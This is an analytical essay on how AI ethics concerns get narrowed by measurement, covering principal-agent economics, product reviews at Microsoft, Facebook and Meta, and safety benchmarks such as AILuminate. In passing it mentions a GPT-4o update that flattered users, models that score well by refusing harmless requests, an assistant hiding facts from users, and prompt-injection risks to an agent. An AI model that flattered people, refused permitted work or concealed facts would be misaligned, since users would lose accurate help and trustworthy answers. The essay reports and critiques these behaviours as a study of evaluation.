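Unmeasured work can suffer even if the measure is excellent and nobody's values change. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. This could happen even if the tests measured basic skills very well, because a teacher's time is limited and the scheme pays for only some of the ways she could use it.

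A small example shows how large the loss can be. A team has 10 hours to divide between a concern with a measure (a hours) and a concern without one (b hours). The value of its work is √a + √b, so each further hour on either concern adds less than the one before. The team divides its time to earn as much credit as it can:

| What earns credit | a | b | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concerns in full | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
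| The second concern at half credit | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| The second concern at a tenth | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| Only the first concern | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

With half credit for the second concern, the team maximises √a + ½√b. An extra hour adds 1/(2√a) if spent on the first concern and 1/(4√b) if spent on the second. These are equal when a is four times b, so the team spends 8 hours on the first concern and 2 on the second.

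If only the measured concern earns credit, the team loses 29% of the value it could have produced. It would have to work 20 hours on the measured concern to make up the loss. Giving half credit for the second concern recovers more than four-fifths of the loss, which is a strong argument for rough measures, but only if they reward real work. If the team can earn the half credit by filling in forms that help nobody, it will spend 2 hours on them, and the value will fall to √8, or 2.83, which is lower than with no measure for the second concern at all.

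The loss disappears if work on the measured concern helps the unmeasured one enough. Better instructions for raters, for instance, might improve the tests for several harms at once. Suppose every hour on the measured concern also does the work of half an hour on the unmeasured one. A team that spends all 10 hours on the measured concern then produces √10 + √5, or about 5.40, and no other split does better. In this example, about 0.38 of an hour, rather than half, would be enough to remove the loss.

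Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule that, leaving aside the cost of exposing workers to risk, the reward for measured work should equal its value minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The reward should be higher if the two kinds of work help each other, and it can be zero if they compete strongly enough. In one of their examples, a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and considers the job worthless without them. The homeowner should then pay a flat fee with no bonus for speed. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide their time as the client wishes.

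A flat fee gives up the extra effort a bonus would have produced, and a company will want a great deal of effort against something like child abuse material. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another solution, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. If two people each had five hours and a single concern, the person with the unmeasured concern would have no measured work to drift towards, and the value would be 4.47 again. This is a good argument for the separate ethics and policy teams at large AI companies, as long as the company keeps paying for that person's hours and acts on what she finds.

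### Concerns without a common scale

Some concerns have no measure because few people have tried to make one. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers, most of them published by 2023. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, and transparency, privacy and trust brought the total to about 90%. Seven other principles, including dignity and "freedom and autonomy", shared the remaining tenth.

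Autonomy and dignity may still be measurable. Trust is also hard to find in a model's output, and 96.4% of its measures assess how people interact with the system. Yet researchers had produced 84 measures of trust, more than the 79 for all seven neglected principles combined. Lack of attention probably explains at least part of the gap.

Two concerns can each be measurable even if they can't be measured on one scale. A company might have a good test of its chatbot's candour and another of its kindness, and still have no correct way to decide how much candour to give up for a given gain in kindness. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.

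The best argument that incommensurable values exist starts with two versions of a chatbot. Version A is more candid, version B is kinder, and after careful thought you judge neither to be better. If they were exactly equal in value, any small improvement to A would make it better than B. But suppose engineers make A slightly more accurate, and you still don't think it is better than B. Then the original versions were not equal, and since neither was better, no pair of numbers can represent their value. The philosopher Joseph Raz took this pattern to be the mark of incommensurability.

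The best argument on the other side is that people have to choose anyway, and that without an exchange rate they can end up worse off by their own standards. A company with the improved A might swap it for B, which it doesn't consider worse, and later swap B for the original A for the same reason, leaving it with a product it considers worse than the one it started with. According to this argument, the company has to act as though there were a rate to rule this out. The case of the two chatbots would then show only that people don't know the rate, or, as the philosopher John Broome argues, that it is vague which version is better.

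The second argument doesn't prove that a rate exists, because the company could avoid the bad swap just by remembering what it gave up. But the argument is right that calling values incommensurable doesn't remove the need to choose, since whoever approves a release has accepted some amount of candour and some amount of kindness.

For a release review, both views are reasons not to combine all concerns into one ethics score. The total would be arbitrary if there is no exchange rate between them, and a guess if there is one but nobody knows it. Neither view justifies leaving a concern unmeasured, since a company can report separate scores and say who weighed them and why. The ten-hour example assumes a common scale because it adds √a to √b. Without that scale, we couldn't calculate that the team had lost 1.31 units of value, but we could still see that the second concern had received no hours.

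## Product review inside companies

Before releasing a product, a company has to weigh the concerns that have scores against those that don't. Large technology companies usually do this in a product review. The product team describes the product to reviewers, tests it, fixes some of the problems and asks for approval. A concern can drop out at any of these stages, or last through all of them without changing anything.

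### One concern at Microsoft

Microsoft publishes a fairly detailed account of its process. Its six AI principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Under accountability, Microsoft asks how it can "create oversight so that humans can be accountable and in control". That question matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions. One agent, Copilot Cowork, sends emails and manages calendars in a user's Microsoft 365 account.

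Microsoft turns its principles into written requirements in the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook it first issued in 2019 and has recently rebuilt. Core requirements apply to every AI model, platform and application, and others apply only in particular scenarios, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. A product team answers a few factual questions about what it is building, and software sends the team the relevant requirements.

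Microsoft also requires a Sensitive Use review for some products. A product needs one if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. These criteria are much broader than a list of harm categories, and people can invoke them without a test for human rights. Microsoft handled more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release.

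Cowork qualified because it acts on the user's behalf. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified the main risks as attempts to trick the agent into breaking its rules, malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, harmful content, and inaccurate or unreliable work. The developers tested Cowork for these risks and made it ask for explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and more generally in June.

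By the end of the review, human control had come to mean an approval step and a set of tests for attacks and errors. This is useful because anyone can check, for example, whether the agent asked before it sent an email. But a user who approves 40 emails in a morning without reading them has little control, and the count of approvals would be the same if they had read every one. Reviewers who took the approvals as proof of control would be substituting the count for control itself.

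Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. Some managers would like such evaluations, and some might be accurate. A company can evidently build a moral concern into a product as a prohibition without first quantifying the harm, because it only needs to test whether the agent obeys.

The number of reviews doesn't show how much influence the reviewers had. A company that reviewed 450 cases could have approved them all unchanged or stopped half of them.

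### What ethics staff told interviewers

Much of what outsiders know about how companies decide whether to launch a product after testing it comes from interviews with staff. The main studies are several years old, so they describe earlier versions of today's reviews.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, combined fieldwork with interviews of 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. They found that people in the industry trusted talented engineers to judge ethical questions, expected technology to solve social problems, and treated the market as the limit of what a company could do. These beliefs shaped the ethics work, and they make a checklist attractive because engineers can fill it in, it looks like a technical solution, and it costs little. One research leader said that staff will ignore a review they see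 as a pointless roadblock, since nothing forces them to take part.

Metcalf and his co-authors worried that checklists would create an "illusion of completion", in which people think they have dealt with ethics because they have finished the form. They also argued that companies learn mostly from one another's public scandals, so they all guard against the same extreme cases and overlook the same everyday failings. Moss and Metcalf were more sympathetic to procedures like checklists in their 2020 report on ethics owners.

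*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) draws on the lead author's interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers, and on about 40 hours the team spent observing talks and conferences. She contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so those who agreed may not be typical.

Their interviewees found ethics hard to quantify in companies that rewarded people for moving metrics. One had interned at a company that depended on user engagement, meaning how much people click, share and keep looking. His team wanted to slow down some activity on the platform to prevent harm. To persuade managers, the team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing that activity down. He never saw anyone produce such evidence while he was there. Nobody had to prove that leaving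 the product alone was safe, so if a concern had no dollar figure attached, the product stayed as it was.

Other engineers were willing to act but wanted a numerical target. When an ethics worker recommended tools for checking a model's fairness, they asked him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no good answer, because neither the law nor the research supplied one.

A company may also fail to act on a concern that it can measure well. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports 2023 interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Ethics staff had a good deal of control over finding and measuring problems, but product teams decided what to do about them. One team added a fairness metric to the software its company used to compare product versions, but then found it much harder to get anyone to act on the results. At a company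 with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major launch was told that there were three months left and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Measurement seems to help a concern get into the discussion, while money and law have more to do with whether the company acts on it. A product manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when a fix would hurt the product badly and the company faced no legal risk soon, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today." This complicates the narrowing claim, because it suggests that concerns can lose influence even when they can be measured.

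A few participants also said that much of their teams' work had moved to legal compliance, which left too few resources for explaining how systems reach their results and for giving users more say. One, who had worked on transparency before the change, thought the team now served the company rather than the people who used its products. These are only a few people's accounts, and no budget figures support them. The participants also blamed the law's priorities rather than the difficulty of measuring transparency, although compliance is easier to verify.

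### Bias and misinformation at Facebook

In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, Hao (2021) closely followed Facebook's responsible AI team. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, started the team in April 2018, soon after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of tens of millions of users. His brief was to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. The team, which had few resources at first, discussed many ideas, including software that would detect comments with extreme views and hide them unless a user chose to see them.

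In August 2018, President Trump and other Republicans accused technology companies of suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero, and bias became the team's top priority. The team got more money and staff, and developed Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare how accurate a model is for different groups of users, such as speakers with different accents.

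The team was not responsible for misinformation or political polarization, though Facebook knew about both problems. In 2016 a company researcher found that 64% of the times users joined extremist groups, they did so through Facebook's own recommendations. A later task force concluded that reducing polarization would also reduce engagement, and most of its proposals were never adopted. A former researcher told Hao that his team had repeatedly found that models designed to maximise engagement made users more polarized.

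Facebook denied that it had worked on bias to protect its growth or to get ahead of regulation, and said it had created the team "because it was the right thing to do". It also said many teams dealt with misinformation, each in its own part of the platform. Hao checked the company's list of these efforts and found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. Yann LeCun, one of Facebook's leading AI scientists, complained on Twitter that the article was full of factual errors and wrongly assumed bad intentions. According to The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021), he argued that polarization had risen in America before Facebook existed and had fallen in many other countries where people used Facebook just as much.

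Later that year, Facebook made a more general defence in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), its reply to a different investigation. It pointed out that some of its researchers' ideas would do more damage to other important goals than they were worth. The point is reasonable, and some of the task force's proposals may have been bad, but it doesn't explain why a team with a brief as broad as Quiñonero's ended up working mainly on bias.

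Quiñonero's team is an example of displacement, since bias came to dominate an agenda that had also included polarization. Facebook's researchers had measured polarization repeatedly, so difficulty in scoring it does not explain the shift. According to Hao, the shift happened because reducing polarization would have lowered engagement, the number the company cared about most. Engineers could often make a model equally accurate for different groups while keeping engagement as the goal.

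Hao also reported that, before Fairness Flow was in use, policy staff under Joel Kaplan, a Facebook vice president, checked whether models that detect misinformation treated conservatives fairly. They took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher said the staff once blocked a detector that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and would not allow it until his team removed the difference in its effect on the two groups.

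A made-up example shows why he thought this made the detector pointless. Suppose one group of users posts 300 false medical claims, another posts 100, and a detector catches 80% of each, which is 240 and 80. To catch equal numbers from both groups without improving the detector, the company would have to let through another 160 false claims from the first group. The total caught would fall from 320 to 160, and the detector would be much more lenient towards the first group than the second.

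Quiñonero's team later wrote guidance that rejected this idea of fairness. Under it, a model should flag more of one side's posts if that side posts more misinformation. But Facebook did not enforce the guidance, and the teams that ran the news feed and the advertising service did not have to test for fairness. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of blocking such projects and said journalists had mischaracterised a few separate cases.

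### Automated review at Meta

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, has since changed who reviews its products. Until recently, human assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach the company's billions of users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) describes internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

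Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, still using human expertise for novel and complex issues, and auditing the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews involving AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI in its reviews, along with human checks. That seems right for routine updates, where assessors might otherwise answer the same questions hundreds of times.

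Critics doubted that product teams would notice the less routine cases. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that these assessments need expertise from several disciplines and that AI cannot do them accurately.

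A questionnaire can cover known concerns, such as whether a feature collects children's data, but not problems that nobody thought of when writing it. The job of Meta's human assessors was to debate how a change might go wrong in unforeseen ways. The documents describe a procedure, not a product that did damage, so they give a reason to expect omissions but don't show that any occurred. Microsoft also uses a questionnaire to sort its products, but its Sensitive Use criteria are meant to send serious cases to people. At Meta, according to NPR, product teams largely decide whether to ask for a human review.

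### Why short lists help

An employee who thinks a launch should wait is much better off if she can point to an agreed threshold, because she can report that the product failed it instead of risking her career on her own judgement. One ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be loud about slowing things down, because the process had no place for it. Another left his company because he expected that he would someday find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work, faced more of this pressure.

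A short list also creates duties that other people can check. If a company promises only to be fair, a manager who launches a biased product can say that she gave fairness a lot of thought. If it promises that a speech recogniser's error rate will never be more than five percentage points higher for one accent than for another, colleagues can check whether she has kept the promise before launch, and regulators can check afterwards.

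The Facebook case supports this defence. Fairness was a broad ideal there with no required definition, so Kaplan's staff could apply their own. If the company had made the responsible AI team's guidance compulsory, the researchers with the medical-misinformation detector could have cited a written rule in support.

Measured concerns sometimes change products. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1, it found that the model could draw children even when the prompt didn't explicitly ask for them, as with "people jumping on a trampoline". Because child safety was firmly on its list of concerns, the team made the safety filter stricter, even though it knew this would also block some harmless pictures.

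Rules seem to matter as much as numbers. At some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, ethics reviews were optional at first, and staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Once leaders made the reviews compulsory, product teams expected them and had to think about possible harms in advance. There was no such rule for the fairness metric that nobody acted on.

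These are good reasons for a company to have a short list and enforce it, but not to limit its review to that list. Someone who objects to a product can still cite a child-safety threshold if the company also has to answer her worry about users' independence. The main drawbacks of a broader review are the time it takes and the risk that product teams will resent its open-ended questions and look for ways around it.

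### Concerns without a number

Legal duties have the best record of getting product teams to act, and they don't have to involve a score. One of Ahlawat's interviewees said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement outweighs any amount of disagreement from executives. Existing or expected laws have led some companies to create whole teams to make ad delivery fairer or to document their models. Meta has had to review its products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. When it automated its risk reviews, it kept decisions about products and user data in the European Union with its headquarters in Ireland, which NPR suggested might partly shield European users from the changes.

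But a legal duty can be too vague to add much. Ahlawat and her co-authors draw on Ari Waldman, a legal scholar who studies how companies comply with privacy law. European law lets a company process personal data if it has a "legitimate interest", but barely defines the term, so the company's own lawyers have a lot of room to decide what counts. A duty to hold a review also doesn't guarantee a thorough one. Meta's agreement with the Commission did not stop the company from planning to automate most of its assessments.

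A panel of experts with a veto could stop a launch over something it cannot measure. Meta's assessors had roughly this power under the old system. Ahlawat and her co-authors found that, at companies with well-developed procedures, specific people approved each stage of a release and could insist on essential changes at once while leaving slower ones for later. Without a veto, ethics staff have to bargain. In one generative AI launch, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and replies. The product team refused to limit a feature it expected to sell well, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

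It matters who can veto a launch. In Hao's account of Facebook, the people who vetoed the medical-misinformation detector had no special knowledge of medicine and worked for the department that managed the company's relations with politicians. A veto would be more trustworthy if it were held by people whose own work doesn't depend on the result and who have to explain their decisions in writing.

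Writing down the reasons for a decision takes little effort and can record a worry that has no score. If the people who approved the GPT-4o update in 2025 had been required to explain in writing why they set aside their testers' unease, they might have taken it more seriously, and others could have examined their reasoning later. At some companies in Ahlawat's study, senior leaders read the review documents closely and asked whether a team had selected favourable data. Ethics staff used the same documents to set further requirements before a release. This suggests that paperwork can change products, though the evidence comes from people who worked on the reviews. But Waldman found that companies produced extensive privacy documentation and still protected people's privacy weakly.

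Companies can also consult the people a product will affect. Before launching Copilot Health, which answers questions using people's health records and data from devices such as fitness trackers, Microsoft asked more than 250 clinicians and members of the public to judge its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. It also studied what users from different social and economic backgrounds expected. In May 2026 it opened the product, at first only to selected adults in the United States. Microsoft says it set this limit to match the people it had studied. The people it consulted had no power to refuse the product.

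It is hard to know how often any of these safeguards stops a product. In a survey that Ali and her co-authors cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. But companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, so reviews may stop more products than outsiders can see. Microsoft could help by publishing how many of its 450 sensitive cases ended in a change or a refusal, and why.

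## Harm lists and safety benchmarks

Many of the tests reviewers rely on are benchmarks built by people outside the company. The builders define a harm category, write prompts that invite a model to break the rules, and collect its answers. A judge, often another AI model, marks each answer as acceptable or not. The score is the share of prompts the model refused or the share of its answers that broke the rules. Each of these steps can leave out part of the original moral concern.

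### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, is unusually well documented. Its first full version covers 12 hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Five are physical: violent crime, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction. Five are non-physical: hate, defamation, privacy breaches, intellectual property infringement, and non-violent crimes such as fraud. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice about health, money, law or elections, are harmful only in some settings. Contractors supplied 24,000 prompts, with 1,000 per hazard for practice and another 1,000 per hazard for official grading.

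A group of AI models judges the answers. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that three people had each labelled, using the majority label. It keeps the official prompts and the group's exact make-up secret so that developers can't train a model specifically to score well on the test, which is a sensible defence against Goodhart's law.

The score is the percentage of answers that break the rules. MLCommons compares it with a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two small, openly available models that do best on the benchmark.

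| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

Suppose a chatbot gives 240 bad answers to the 12,000 official prompts, or 2%. If the reference rate is also 2%, the chatbot gets a Good. If small models improve and the reference rate falls to 1%, the same chatbot gets a Fair. MLCommons expects such improvements to raise the standard over time. The grades are less precise than they look, because the judge marks many acceptable answers as bad and the margin of error can span more than one grade.

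MLCommons also gives one overall grade, meant for non-technical people with questions like "Should I release this system?" Every bad answer counts equally towards it. A chatbot that produced 120 sexual descriptions of children would be marked down as much as one that gave 120 pieces of tax advice without a disclaimer. The separate grades for each hazard would show the difference, but someone who read only the overall grade would miss it.

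### What MLCommons left out

The 12 hazards grew out of a pilot version with 13 hazard categories. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains that the working group arrived at the 13 after reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies (systematic lists of hazards or harms), more than 50 datasets, more than 50 papers and at least ten sets of industry content rules. It also interviewed 12 experts from civil society. To qualify, a hazard had to be widely recognised as illegal across countries, or pose an especially serious risk to society or individuals. The lie about smoking in Arneson's example would probably not have met any of these criteria.

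The pilot tested only seven of the 13 categories. The full version included the other six, among them privacy, defamation and specialised advice, and made elections part of specialised advice. Harms that a short list leaves out at first can therefore be added later.

The pilot had three imaginary users: a typical adult, an adult with malicious aims and an adult at risk of self-harm. The full version also dropped the typical adult, so all its imaginary users are malicious or vulnerable. A chatbot that flattered ordinary people, as the GPT-4o update did, could therefore get a good grade. The typical adult's harmless questions could have shown whether a model refuses too much, but the working group didn't have the resources to score the pilot for that.

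Both versions use single questions and answers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes the cumulative effects of repeated use and dangers that emerge over a long conversation.

The rule for specialised advice is a clear case of substitution. Raters must check whether an answer contains a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, and must ignore whether the advice is accurate. If someone asks how many painkillers to take, an answer with a dangerously high dose can pass if it adds "please check with a doctor", while the correct dose without a disclaimer fails. MLCommons's choice is understandable, because checking a dose takes medical knowledge and spotting a disclaimer does not. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the things they don't test. But a buyer who sees a grade of Very Good for health advice could easily assume that the advice is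 accurate.

The full version does not cover bias, but a group that MLCommons supports has been working on a way to add it. To make the problem "more tractable", the group began with stereotypes about men and women in American English. It writes pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and compares how positive the model's two answers sound. If a chatbot recommended nursing to a girl and engineering to her brother in equally positive terms, this comparison would find no difference. The group regards the work as a prototype and has designed it so that others can add more kinds of bias.

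Ghosh and colleagues also say that the benchmark leaves out "untestable" hazards such as environmental impact. This is close to direct evidence for the narrowing claim, since the builders excluded a hazard because they couldn't test it. But environmental impact is untestable only in the sense that prompting a model won't reveal it. A developer can measure the electricity it uses to train a model, and several have published such figures. Another team may also be working on environmental impact.

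According to *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), almost all the harm taxonomies it covers are top-down, meaning that researchers define the categories first and then find or write prompts to match. MLCommons could instead have let red teamers probe models freely and built its categories from what they found. That might have turned up problems nobody had listed, like dangerous advice with a polite disclaimer, though the results would have been harder to compare across models.

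### What most benchmarks measure

AILuminate's limits are common. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, an early survey of the field, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) distinguished three things to evaluate: what a system does by itself, what happens when people use it, and its effects on wider society. For misinformation, researchers can count a chatbot's false statements, study whether users believe them, or examine whether people's trust in shared sources of news declines. The survey found that most safety evaluation was of the first kind. Weidinger and her colleagues considered this kind necessary but not sufficient, because whether a false statement does any damage depends on who reads it and where.

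A review of 210 safety benchmarks, published in January 2026, suggests that this had not changed much. Of these benchmarks, 81% tested only known risks chosen in advance, 79% relied on pass/fail rates, and just over two-thirds used single exchanges with a model. Only 36 distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their cutoffs. The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative.

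There are good reasons for some of these figures. Most benchmarks test known risks because looking for new ones is the job of red teaming, and pass/fail marks make it easier for judges to agree. But only 34% of the benchmarks stated what they left out, which is harder to excuse. A few sentences would be enough, and without them a reader can't tell whether a missing concern was judged minor, left to others or forgotten.

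### How often people ask

A refusal rate also says nothing about how often people make the kind of request that the model should refuse. The researchers behind the 2026 review suggest a simple correction:

expected failures per query = (1 − refusal rate) × real-world prevalence

They took refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark whose categories come from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. For prevalence they used WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o were as follows:

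| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 50.0% | 5.93% | 2,965 |
| Violence and extremism | 48.9% | 0.79% | 404 |
| Hate and toxicity | 68.2% | 0.14% | 45 |
| Self-harm | 81.1% | 0.05% | 9 |

GPT-4o refused about half the test prompts in each of the top two categories, but the expected number of failures is seven times higher for sexual content because people ask for it much more often.

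The correction can reverse the order of two models. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85.1% of prompts across these four categories, and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, refused 82.9%. But Llama refused more of the sexual prompts. Across all four categories combined, Claude has about 2,000 expected failures per 100,000 queries and Llama has 1,370.

These results don't show that Llama was safer. Sexual content makes up 87% of GPT-4o's expected failures in the table, and it is the category where people disagree most about whether a failure is bad. AILuminate lets companies turn off this category for products where adults want sexual content. If one bad answer about violence does more than seven times as much damage as one about sex, violence is GPT-4o's bigger problem. The formula also assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, though many real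 requests are probably milder.

To account for severity, the researchers multiply the result by the damage each failure does. They illustrate this with copyright on a platform that has 1,000 daily users and about three million queries a year. They assume that 1% of queries try to trick the model into copying protected work, that the model fails on 1% of those, and that one failure in 1,000 leads to legal action costing about $30,000. This comes to roughly 300 failures and $10,000 in legal costs a year. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are only rough orders of magnitude.

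But the $10,000 is the platform's expected legal bill rather than the writers' loss. It includes nothing for the 999 in 1,000 failures that nobody takes to court. The researchers used court awards because American courts record them, so even this attempt to make benchmarks more realistic relied on the kind of damage that was easiest to look up. One can count how often users ask for pornography, but the method has no obvious place for harms that nobody requests, such as an assistant hiding a pension from a user.

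### What developers publish

Benchmarks matter less if developers don't run them or don't publish the results. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The study scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A 0 meant the report didn't mention the subject, and a 3 meant it gave enough detail to understand the evaluation.

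Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but some of that gap probably comes from how Reuel and her co-authors found their sources. They searched for outside papers on each subject by name and kept only those that had passed peer review. A paper about bias will describe its bias tests in detail, while a developer's report gets a zero for every subject it skips. The scores also measure how much detail a report contains, not the quality of the tests, so the gap doesn't mean that outsiders are three times as careful. The comparison does show that much of the detailed evidence comes from outsiders, after the release it might have influenced.

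Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what pay. Yet only 15 of the 186 reports by developers (8%) mentioned data labelling work.

Sensitive content was the best-covered subject overall. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and their explanations only partly fit the narrowing claim. One said sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the other subjects, which are "fairly nebulous". Another said companies concentrate on toxic language because it threatens their reputation more than bias and unequal performance do, and because it already has a place in their risk management. Both could be right, since a racial slur in a chatbot's reply is easy to score and can also bring bad press.

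Environmental reporting is a better test, because developers had already shown they could do it. Reports on models released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 for environmental costs. Three years later the average was 0.18, although measuring electricity had not become harder. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies left it out to avoid looking bad. Another said their company played down bias because of the political climate. Reuel and her co-authors think, however, that a lack of reliable methods is part of the problem for privacy and the treatment of workers. Some of these gaps seem to be due to difficulty of measurement and others to self-interest, much as Ahlawat's interviews with ethics staff suggested.

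Reuel and colleagues describe a general decline in reporting, but their most recent figures are less clear. The average reporting score across all seven subjects fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the third, the highest since early 2024. The score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and the score for privacy from zero to 0.64, while the score for the environment fell further and the score for labour stayed at zero. The jump may mean little, since the third quarter included only 11 models and the mix of developers changes every quarter. Following the same company over time gives better evidence of decline. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the most recent one in the study.

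Even this study leaves out effects on people and society, such as inequality, loss of trust and the concentration of authority. The taxonomy it uses covers them, but Reuel and her co-authors ruled them out of scope because they depend on how people use a model. They kept to subjects that a developer can control and often assess before anyone uses the model. That was a reasonable way to make 186 reports comparable, but it means we can't tell from the study whether developers neglect the wider effects. A company could score 3 on all seven subjects without having considered them.

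### Eight benchmarks and three factors

A company could run many benchmarks and still learn only a few things. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with eight benchmarks and 192 models. They borrowed a method from school examinations, in which the chance that a model gives the approved answer to a question is

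P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level on the benchmark, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 2, a model whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and a model one unit above it has an 88% chance. The researchers fitted this formula to each of the eight benchmarks, which gave every model one level for each. They then checked which levels rose and fell together across the 134 models with complete scores.

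Three factors accounted for 77% of the differences between models. A single factor accounted for only 47%, so the eight benchmarks did not all measure one general quality of "safety". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but stress that these names are summaries and not validated concepts. They also can't rule out that two factors would describe the data equally well.

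Models that scored well on HarmBench, which tests whether they refuse harmful requests, also scored well on the similar SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89). The same models tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. So a model can raise its score on the harm benchmarks just by refusing more of everything. If a company averages five refusal benchmarks and one benchmark for harmless requests, a model that refuses ten percentage points more requests of every kind gains ten points on each of the first five and loses ten on the last. Its average rises by 6.7 points, even though it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

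Benchmark labels can also mislead. Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusal, but models' scores on it correlated with their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. AdvBench, another refusal test, grouped with a health benchmark to form the "contextual harm" factor. These two are also the only benchmarks in the study that score answers by matching set phrases, so the factor might partly reflect the scoring method. Another paper, *Safetywashing*, reports that differences in models' general ability largely explain their scores on many safety benchmarks. The research institute Ai2 found that the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark related more closely to safety, and the harmless ones to general reasoning.

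The study doesn't show that AI safety has narrowed to three concerns, because a factor is a way in which models differ. Two separate concerns will look like one factor if companies that work on the first also tend to work on the second. For example, a model that refuses to help make a nerve agent will usually refuse to write racist abuse as well, because its developer trained it to refuse both, even though they are different moral problems.

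The analysis also could not have found a concern that none of the eight benchmarks covers. Five of them test whether models refuse harmful requests, so the prominence of refusal is unsurprising. If someone added a good test of whether assistants hide relevant facts from users, a fourth factor might appear. But if every model hid them equally often, no such factor would appear, however serious the problem was, because the method detects only differences between models. For the same reason, the researchers had to drop questions that every model answered the same way.

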